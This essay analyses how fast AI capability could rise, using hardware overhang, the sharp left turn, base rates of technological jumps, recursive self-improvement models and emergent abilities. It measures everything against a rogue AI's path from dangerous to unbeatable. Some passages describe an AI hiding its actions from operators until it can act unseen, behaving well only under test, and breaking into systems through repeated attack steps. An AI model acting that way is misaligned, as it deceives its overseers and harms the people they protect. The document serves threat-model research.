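A hardware overhang exists when developers have much more computing power than a new method needs. Suppose a new method needs 1,000 chips to match a human expert, and a developer already owns 100,000. The developer could run 100 copies almost immediately, or try a system 100 times larger. If the developer had owned only 1,000 chips when the method was discovered, it could have run one copy and added more as it bought hardware.

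In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky described a stronger version of the argument. People can't enlarge their own brains, but a developer could make a working artificial mind 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips, and could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. He suggested that the enlarged system could have more brainpower than went into designing the original, and so could design a better one.

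AI Impacts doubts that hardware alone could cause a jump. If adding chips produced outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous numbers of them by the time AI reached any given level of capability. AI Impacts also concludes that copying software can make an existing jump bigger but probably can't create one. A company that writes a good audio player can put it on millions of machines, for example, but each machine already has a slightly worse one.

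An overhang therefore produces a jump only alongside a sudden discovery, and the size of the jump depends on how insight and computing power combine. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo considers two ways this could work. If they multiply, an insight that doubles what every chip achieves adds 10 units of capability to a system with 10 units of computing power and 1,000 units to a system with 1,000, so the jump is bigger the later the insight arrives. If an insight instead adds a fixed 10 units, it matters less as computing power grows. Ngo's best guess is that AI used to be closer to the additive case, when programs relied on specialist knowledge of each task. He finds it more plausible that the two now multiply, because researchers mainly use insights to get more out of large amounts of computing.

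Leading developers now train and run their models on huge numbers of chips, which leaves few idle, so they are unlikely to get a jump in capability just by switching on more hardware. But a developer that found a far more efficient algorithm could take most of its chips off current models and other work and give them to the new system. Having so many chips to reassign could make the jump from a new algorithm much larger.

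### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in areas far beyond their training, including areas where they could reshape the world. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects their alignment not to carry over. In a later post, he says the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had.

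Human evolution is again the main comparison. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, and so favoured a desire for sex. Once people became capable enough to invent contraception, they could satisfy this desire without having children, so it no longer reliably led to the result that selection had favoured. Soares fears that training could similarly give an AI motives that produce good behaviour only in situations like those in its training.

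Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, denies that human evolution is evidence that AI capability will jump. In the argument he is answering, evolution slowly built human brains, which then learned much faster than evolution could improve them. AI training would likewise create something inside the AI that gained abilities faster than training could add them. There is an important difference between the two cases in how learning gets passed on. An animal's genes don't carry what it learned during its life, so human knowledge could grow very quickly once people were able to teach one another. Developers have no such barrier, because they can train a new model on what people and earlier models have written.

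Either of Soares's two claims could be true without the other. AI systems might suddenly gain wide-ranging abilities and still stay aligned. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why alignment methods might also fail without any jump in capability. People can learn from failures only while they can survive them, and their safeguards have to keep working after that period ends, even if capability rises smoothly throughout.

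Suppose U is 75 and AI systems arrive at 73, 74, 75 and 76. Each step is tiny, but developers have to choose the safeguards for the system at 76 using evidence from systems that could not have won. An AI's behaviour might also change abruptly even if its abilities do not. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky considers an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing. If it wants to act against its operators, it has good reason to wait, because they would probably catch it. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason. Perfect behaviour in tests of the earlier system could therefore be weak evidence of how the later one will behave.

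*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities do. For example, a model might understand what people would want in an unfamiliar situation before it could do much there. The review suggests that the two sides may be imagining different amounts of supervision. People who check an AI's work frequently can correct it as it moves into new areas, but an AI that learns by itself for a long time may go well beyond anything they have checked. The review is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work.

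Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their overall case depends on a jump. They write in the supplement that their case requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They consider a fast takeoff fairly likely, and they bring up thresholds mainly as a reason to act soon.

### How often past technologies jumped

Researchers can count how often other technologies have jumped instead of arguing from how intelligence works. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) is the largest such effort discussed in the takeoff debate. The researchers collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They chose a measure for each, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and looked for historical data.

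They applied Katja Grace's measure to each new data point, counting how many years the point was ahead of the earlier trend. They recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the break "robust".

| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a discontinuity of more than 10 years | 20 |
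| Trends with one of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with one that was both large and robust | 12 |
| Events that caused a large, robust discontinuity | 10 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden jump in capability. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached around 4,500, roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Grace lists several possible reasons: scientists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, the United States spent a vast sum on developing the bomb, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to work.

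High-temperature superconductors followed a different pattern. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists believed that theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and the next year a related one that worked above 90 kelvin. The jump was equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast.

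Grace noticed similar accelerations elsewhere. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, defenders who have just survived one jump should expect less time before the next advance.

Some jumps also happened when a steadily improving technology first became good enough for a particular task. Early aeroplanes got faster each year but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When two pilots first crossed without stopping in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. Intercontinental missiles later produced a similar jump, which Grace thinks an observer following the progress of rockets could have predicted. AI capability might likewise appear to jump when a system's weakest necessary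 skill becomes good enough.

The main weakness of the study is that AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The researchers found large, robust discontinuities in 32% of these trends, and because of how they chose them, they treat that figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general. They may also have missed some discontinuities, because they examined certain trends over short periods. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selective sample and found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those met a standard like AI Impacts' "large and robust", a possibility Sempere considers, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

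Before finishing the count, AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low" and said it had seen no argument that justified expecting a large discontinuity in AI. Grace wrote in 2020 that discontinuities had proved more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The earlier verdict therefore rests partly on a base rate that the group later revised upwards.

Ngo questions whether most of these technologies are good comparisons. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he suggests looking at fields where a crucial resource was becoming exponentially cheaper, as computing power has for AI. Fields that rely on DNA sequencing would be one example.

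### What the arguments imply for the response window

If the human–chimpanzee argument is right, capability may rise very steeply during a period of otherwise ordinary progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes an admittedly forced comparison between evolution and AI research. The seven million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and the same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. If the gap between D and U were a quarter of the capability gained in that year, the response window would last about three months. Defenders who needed three months to detect the danger and respond would have no usable time.

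The effect of a missing insight would depend on when somebody found it. Suppose capability is rising by 15 points a year, with D at 60 and U at 75, and a discovery then adds 60 points overnight. If the best system is at 55, capability skips the window. If it is at 65, defenders have already had four months but lose the remaining eight. The discovery leaves the window intact only if it comes after capability has passed U, when the window has already closed.

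A hardware overhang would make either kind of advance harder to contain, because the developer could use the spare chips to run many copies of a new system before defenders had studied one. U would be lower if those copies cooperated. But if each new system is only slightly better than the last, spare chips don't create a jump in capability.

The alignment part of the sharp left turn could reduce the usable time without shortening the window. If existing safeguards stopped working at D and defenders needed 9 months to develop new ones, on top of 3 months of delays, they would use up a 12-month window even if progress were smooth.

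Jumps of a century or more of progress have happened, but we can't tell from the historical record whether one will fall between D and U. The threshold AI Impacts used may also be too high for this question, because it recorded only discontinuities of more than ten years, and the gap in the simple model is only one year of progress wide. Its chess data include a 2008 result that was four years ahead of the trend, which Grace mentions only as an eye-catching point in a very smooth series. At 15 points a year, a four-year jump would be 60 points, four times the width of the gap.

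## How AI that improves AI could shorten the window without a jump

Capability can also cross the gap between D and U quickly when each new system is only slightly better than the last. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, which runs in a loop:

1. A developer builds a better AI system.
2. Copies of the system do research that people used to do, so the developer has more research labour.
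3. The extra labour produces better software, such as a training method that needs only half as many chips.
4. The developer uses that software to build a better AI system, and the loop begins again.

The loop can run on chips the developer already owns, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a data centre.

### Returns to research

The speed of the loop depends partly on how hard it is to find the next improvement. The usual measure of this is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on the software doubles. Software is twice as good if it reaches the same capability with half the computing power. If doubling the total research makes the software twice as good, r is 1, and if it makes the software four times as good, r is 2.

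Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month rises in proportion to the quality of its software. If r is 1, each doubling of quality takes twice as much research as the one before. But the AI is also working twice as fast by then, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much research as the last, and the AI is still working twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. In general:

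length of a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the one before

Doublings therefore get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1.

Suppose that an AI at U needs software 16 times as good as that of an AI at D, which is four doublings. If the first doubling takes six months, the response window has the following lengths.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
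| 0.4 | 6 months | 17 | 48 | 136 | 207 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 40 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 20 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 15 months |
| 3.6 | 6 months | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 13 months |

Six months is a realistic length for the first doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several estimates of how quickly AI software has been improving. Most are between threefold and tenfold a year, which means one doubling every 3.6 to 7.6 months.

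The model assumes that doubling research effort per month doubles progress. This overstates the loop's effect, because in practice two teams may make the same discovery. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this duplication. If doubling the effort raised the rate of progress by only 41%, the window at r = 2 would last 19 months instead of 15. Progress would still speed up above r = 1 and slow down below it, but less sharply.

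### Why the starting speed can matter more than r

If the first doubling takes one month instead of six, a loop with r = 2 crosses the gap in about 2.6 months. With the 3 months of delays used earlier, defenders would not be ready in time.

A weak loop that starts fast can be more dangerous than a strong one that starts slowly. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the window still lasts only 6.6 months. That is less than half the window for r = 2 with a first doubling of six months. If the first doubling takes six months, the window lasts at least about 11 months, however large r is.

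*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more general model. It defines a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. This number measures how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. In the simplest version of the model, starting with more productive research speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the loop amplifies itself.

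Automating AI research could speed up progress from the start because it would give a developer a large new workforce, even before the resulting improvements in AI sped up research further. Researchers estimated in 2025 that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. At eight times the speed, a doubling that would have taken six months would take about three weeks.

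The window also depends on how long the loop has been running when AI reaches D. Suppose r is 2, the first doubling takes six months, and AI is four doublings short of D when the loop starts. By the time the best system reaches D, progress is four times as fast as it was at the start, and the window lasts less than 4 months, instead of the 15 it would last if the loop had started at D. If r is 0.7, the same four doublings lengthen the window from 40 months to about 130.

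Defenders might not notice which of these cases they are in. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* warns that a self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress accelerate. In the table, the second doubling takes 4.2 months if r is 2 and 6 months if r is 1. Defenders with imprecise measurements could easily miss that difference, and by the end of the second doubling, two thirds of the 15-month window is gone.

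### Estimates of r

In 2025, researchers estimated r from how fast AI research labour had grown and how fast software had improved as a result. They then adjusted the figure for limits on computing power and for AI becoming smarter over time. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and thought there was about a 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating after the initial speed-up, at least for a while.

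Over that range, the window in the table runs from 13 months to about 17 years. Compared with the window at r = 1.2, it is 7 months shorter if r is 3.6 but more than 15 years longer if r is 0.4.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains why these estimates are so uncertain. They cover only improvements in training efficiency, although software that makes a finished model cheaper to run also gives a developer more AI labour. They also come from years when developers were buying many more chips. If the chips made some of the discoveries possible, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and progress would be slower once computing power stopped growing. The researchers are also hard to count, because mathematicians and chip designers may contribute to AI software without working on it directly.

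The economic model behind r has its own problems. Economists have checked it in industries that grew by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would be far faster. Taken literally, the model also implies that AI could make infinite progress in a finite time. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, this would take about 20 months. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the disagreement between experts to flawed data and models.

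Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into parts that people can measure separately. Without help from AI, software progress would slow down unless developers kept adding researchers. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by Eth and Davidson among the evidence for this. With AI doing research, progress sustains its own acceleration if the following product is greater than 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better software

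Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In the model behind the table, the second and third factors multiply to 1, so whether progress accelerates depends only on r. But if a 1% improvement in software added only 0.5% to research effort, r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly 4 times needed to sustain acceleration. They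 also find that the increase per point has been rising.

Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, which evaluates AI systems. In a METR research note (2026), they call this calibration very loose and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out an acceleration that is both rapid and long.

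### How far short the loop falls

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns, ideas get harder to find, and developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace. Better AI may then be necessary just to keep progress from slowing.

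Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures put the loop much closer to the threshold than his do. Reaching it would take an increase from 9% to 15%, which is less than double. Their estimate is also rising, so Naam's multiple is weak evidence that the loop will stay below the threshold for long. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

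Part of his case was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating in September 2026. METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This makes that part of his case hard to maintain, though it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

A self-improvement loop that can't sustain itself could still close the response window. Naam himself expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. Lambert (2026) also argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, and still expects a year or more of rapid progress at the leading edge. In the example with r = 0.7 and a one-month start, the gap took less than seven months to cross.

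### Computing power for experiments

Researchers who work on AI have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Suppose 1,000 human researchers share 100,000 chips and a useful experiment takes 100 chips. They can run 1,000 experiments at once. If the developer adds 99,000 AI researchers but no chips, that limit stays the same. The AI researchers can help choose better experiments, but most of their ideas will have to wait.

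Developers already use most of their research chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Some discoveries may also work only at large scale, in which case thousands of small tests wouldn't reveal them. One study they cite found that training methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 for the largest.

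*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that researchers could get around a shortage of chips by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, or by looking for improvements that need no experiments. Better software would also let them run each experiment on fewer chips. In the example, if software became four times as efficient, each experiment would need 25 chips instead of 100, and the same chips could run 4,000 experiments at once. That would help less if the important experiments had to grow along with the models.

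The historical data don't settle which effect is stronger. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. The two were good substitutes in one version of the model, so a developer could make up for a lack of chips with more researchers, but strong complements in the other, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

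Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. More capable AI also earns its developers more money to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop, so it would probably contribute little to a takeoff that lasted only a few months.

### The time needed to train a model

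Even if AI researchers had ideas instantly, a developer would still have to train the next model before it could join the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one trip round this loop the "generation time", and shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time quickly approaches zero. If training always takes three months, the loop can run only four times a year, so progress can't become infinite after 20 months, as it does in the simple model.

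Progress could still speed up enormously. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months, and the first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second three times as good as the first, and the third four times as good as the second. After nine months, the best system is 24 times as good as the one at the start. Growth of this kind is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes it as important and neglected.

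Better software can also shorten training. If software becomes 16 times as efficient, a training run that took four months takes about a week. But the developer has to choose between training an equally good model in a week and a better one in four months, and the loop depends on better models. Developers can also make progress without training a new model from scratch, by finding ways to run an existing model more cheaply or get better work out of it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to speed up this kind of research the most, because the results are easy to check.

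Long training runs would slow the loop down, but they would also turn smooth research progress into large capability jumps. If AI researchers find improvements worth one doubling a month and a training run takes four months, the next model may include four doublings at once. In the example, four doublings cover the whole distance from D to U, so there might be no window at all.

### Tasks that resist automation

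Research consists of many tasks, and a few slow ones can hold up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI can do 90 hours of the work instantly. People still have to do the other 10, so the project gets at most ten times faster, no matter how many copies of the AI are running. A developer might hit this limit if AI could write code and run experiments but lacked the judgement to choose a good research direction.

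The limit rises as AI improves. If AI can do 99 of the 100 hours of work instead of 90, the project's maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore distinguishes greater efficiency, which gives a developer more AI research from each chip, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If those tasks are essential, efficiency alone soon stops helping, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast their share shrinks.

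Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 chips, and AI can improve only the first. Even if AI makes the first process 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5 chips. Progress is fast until the first process needs almost no chips, then stalls until AI can improve the second. An improvement may also have a natural limit. If a piece of software already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

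Even a temporary growth spurt might last long enough to carry AI through the gap, which takes only four doublings in the example. If the spurt ended two doublings above D, AI would stall while it was dangerous but still beatable, and defenders might gain years.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate. He argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that automating it would squeeze a great deal of progress into one year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he compares this to the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

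Patel argues that an AI can be excellent at a narrow job, and that if the job is AI research, the result is systems that are better at many other jobs. He is responding to the objection of a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but he points out that GPT-6, which can solve famous mathematical problems but still can't edit his videos, is far better than GPT-3 at practically everything.

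Another objection, from Cindy Wu, is that AI can improve a score only after somebody has decided what to measure. She argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague ideas, such as good judgement, into scores that a system can't cheat on.

Wu adds that good measures depend on data and training environments that people must create. Patel replies that AI research already has measures that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Others could be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cites a study he funded of public training datasets from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and AI-generated text, and machine-learning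 researchers can work on both without expertise in other fields.

This is a good answer to the claim that data work needs specialists from every field. It is less convincing on judgement, because a system can be very good at raising a score without being good at choosing which line of research is worth a year's work. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help less with new model designs, which are expensive to test, than with improvements that researchers can check cheaply.

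AI that improves AI might accelerate only narrow capabilities, meaning those useful for improving algorithms, while broad ones lag behind. The narrow acceleration might also include programming and much of mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If a rogue AI's capabilities were uneven in this way, the gap between D and U could be wider and the window longer.

### Physical experiments

Some discoveries require physical tests, and a more intelligent researcher can't make a cell culture grow faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates this limit. An agent searches through a pool of hypotheses, some useful and some worthless, and each test takes a fixed time. Intelligence is the probability that the agent picks the best useful hypothesis instead of choosing at random, set at 0.9 for the superintelligent agent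 and 0.1 for the ordinary one.

If half the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one 95% of the time and the ordinary agent 55% of the time, an advantage of about 1.7 times. If only one in a hundred is useful, the rates are about 90% and 11%, an advantage of about 8.3 times. The advantage grows because the superintelligent agent's success rate barely falls, while the ordinary agent now wastes most of its tests. However rare useful hypotheses become, the advantage can't exceed 9 times (0.9 divided by 0.1).

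The full simulation shows the same pattern. When Luuk added three worthless hypotheses for every real one, the superintelligent agent's advantage rose from 1.8 to 7.5 times, but the time it needed rose only from 12 steps to 13. A large advantage over people therefore doesn't mean an AI finishes quickly. In a version where each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

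The simulation leaves out deployed AI systems, researchers' reuse of earlier results to make new discoveries, and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Luuk points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, so conclusions reached by reasoning may still need confirmation. Automated laboratories could shorten some experiments, but they can't eliminate the waiting in all of them.

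Physical experiments do little to slow the software loop itself, because AI researchers mostly test their ideas on computers. Luuk accepts that digital work can go much faster. The need for experiments does more to limit what a rogue AI could do with its intelligence. It could keep the AI below U for months or years if the AI needed a new weapon or a new kind of factory to become unbeatable, but it would give defenders no extra time if the AI could win by breaking into existing systems.

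### Which links now look stronger

Tom Davidson, who published a takeoff model in 2023, reassessed the loop in November 2026 after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. He revised his view of each link upwards, but by different amounts (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

His view changed most on how much research labour better AI provides, which he now thinks is much more than he used to believe. Quality-adjusted labour had risen much more than he expected from about two years' worth of progress on the capability index. If he is right, the 9% estimated by Cunningham and colleagues may be too low for the newest systems.

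Davidson changed his mind only slightly about how far extra labour increases total research effort. Progress at Anthropic had sped up even though its computing power for training was growing no faster than before. That counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips will limit progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

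Davidson also thinks research effort improves AI a bit more than he had believed. Some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier rather than from more effort. He argues that people who doubt that AI labour caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of the effect of research effort by more than he did, because something else must explain the faster progress. This would not apply if Anthropic had also sped up its hiring or its purchases of chips for experiments.

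Davidson finds an intelligence explosion more likely than before but says it "could still go either way". He is more confident that automating AI research would make progress much faster, even if progress never accelerated after that. In the example, a steady doubling every month would take AI from D to U in four months. Delays would take up three of those months, leaving one usable month.

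## What measurements show about jumps and speed

Test scores can show a jump in AI capability or a rise in the speed of progress, but the two can look alike at first. For example, a developer's yearly models might score 10, 12 and 18. The next model might score 20 if the last gain was a single jump, or 28 if progress is accelerating.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 researchers began to argue about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then did much better than chance at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). LaMDA, another family of models, made the same jump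 only at 68 billion.

People can badly misjudge what a larger model will do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context. Its developers thought its design might be to blame and suggested trying a different one. But Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, which had the same general design and was about three times the size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then:

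chance of completing the task = p^20

The following figures are for five versions of an imaginary model whose accuracy at each step rises by 10 percentage points every time.

| Version | Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 11.8 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 69% | 13.8 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 79% | 15.8 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 89% | 17.8 | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

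On a test with 100 of these tasks, the first two versions would probably complete none, the third about one and the fourth about ten. The fifth would complete about 82. Anyone who saw only the final scores might think the fifth version had gained a new ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They gave GPT-3 models two arithmetic tasks on which the models seemed to improve suddenly. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models answered correctly more often than chance, though too rarely for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

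Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could make gradual gains look sudden. But they thought this was at best part of the explanation, because some abilities also appeared suddenly on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long exact answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple choice has a threshold too. On a question with two options, a model gets no marks if it gives the right answer a probability of 49%, but full marks at 51%. When they scored LaMDA on the probabilities it gave to the answers, its sudden gains disappeared.

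This argument is only partly reassuring about rogue AI. If a break-in takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matches the harm. In the table, the attacker's success rate rises from 10% to 82% in one version. Scoring each step separately doesn't make the fifth version less dangerous, but it would have let defenders see the change coming.

A rogue AI might also be able to retry failed steps. With one retry per failed step, its chance of finishing the task is 13% at version 2, 41% at version 3 and 78% at version 4. The chance rises more gradually than without retries, but it starts rising earlier, so a test that allows no retries could make an unsafe system look safe.

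### Sudden gains that better scoring doesn't remove

Later experiments found some jumps that do not depend on the scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on multiple-choice exams. The models' scores began to improve only after their error at predicting text fell below a threshold. The threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability of the correct answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

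*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a leap that looks more like the one in the table. Among the 19 models tested, scores were almost zero below a certain amount of training compute and rose abruptly above it. Using only the weaker models, the researchers could predict the stronger ones' accuracy at every step except the last, which in one set of questions was a simple division. They suggest that errors had built up over the earlier steps.

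Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation between the two sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. The task was to add numbers longer than any the models had seen in training. Most models either learned this well or hardly learned it at all. As model size increased, the share that learned the skill rose gradually, but a series with one model of each size could still jump from failure to success. The split into two groups remained when they used a continuous measure of error.

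They saw something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset part of it at random 80 times and retrained each copy on the same mixture of news text and exam questions. With one mixture, some copies stayed near 0% on a multiple-choice exam, while others reached at least the 25% that guessing would give.

This matters for warning time because training a large model many times is too expensive. Suppose the chance that a model learns a dangerous skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes, and a developer trains one model of each size. There is a 20% chance that the smallest model has the skill and a 19% chance that none of the first three does. The chance rises smoothly with size, but the developer can't tell from that which model will be the first to have the skill. A safe result for one model also doesn't show that a rival's model of the same size is safe.

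Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold in their smallest models. Models with too few layers never learned to add the longer numbers, and successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together, which a scoring rule would not easily explain. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

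Strict scoring probably explains most of the early examples of sudden jumps. The remaining evidence makes it plausible that a single skill can appear abruptly, but much of it comes from very small models, and none of it shows a jump in general capability.

### Sudden effects in mathematics and hacking

AI progress began to have sudden effects in mathematics in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That was more than in the period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In mid-2025, the leading news had been that AI systems could win gold at a mathematics competition for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most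 famous open problem in mathematics.

At the old pace, 32 solutions would have taken more than 30 years. If they had all come in one step, the jump would have easily passed the ten-year threshold AI Impacts used to record discontinuities.

General test scores rose much less. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. A small gain can still have a large effect if many problems are about equally hard. For example, if 30 famous problems all need a capability between 80 and 84, a system that improves from 80 to 84 goes from solving none of them to solving them all.

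*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them in one day. The model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. At that price, a developer can try thousands of problems as soon as it has a good enough model. A rogue AI that had just become able to find a certain type of software flaw might likewise find many of them at once.

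Hacking scores can also rise very quickly from one version to the next. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for the previous version, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training data, which lowered its score from 90.5% to 81%.

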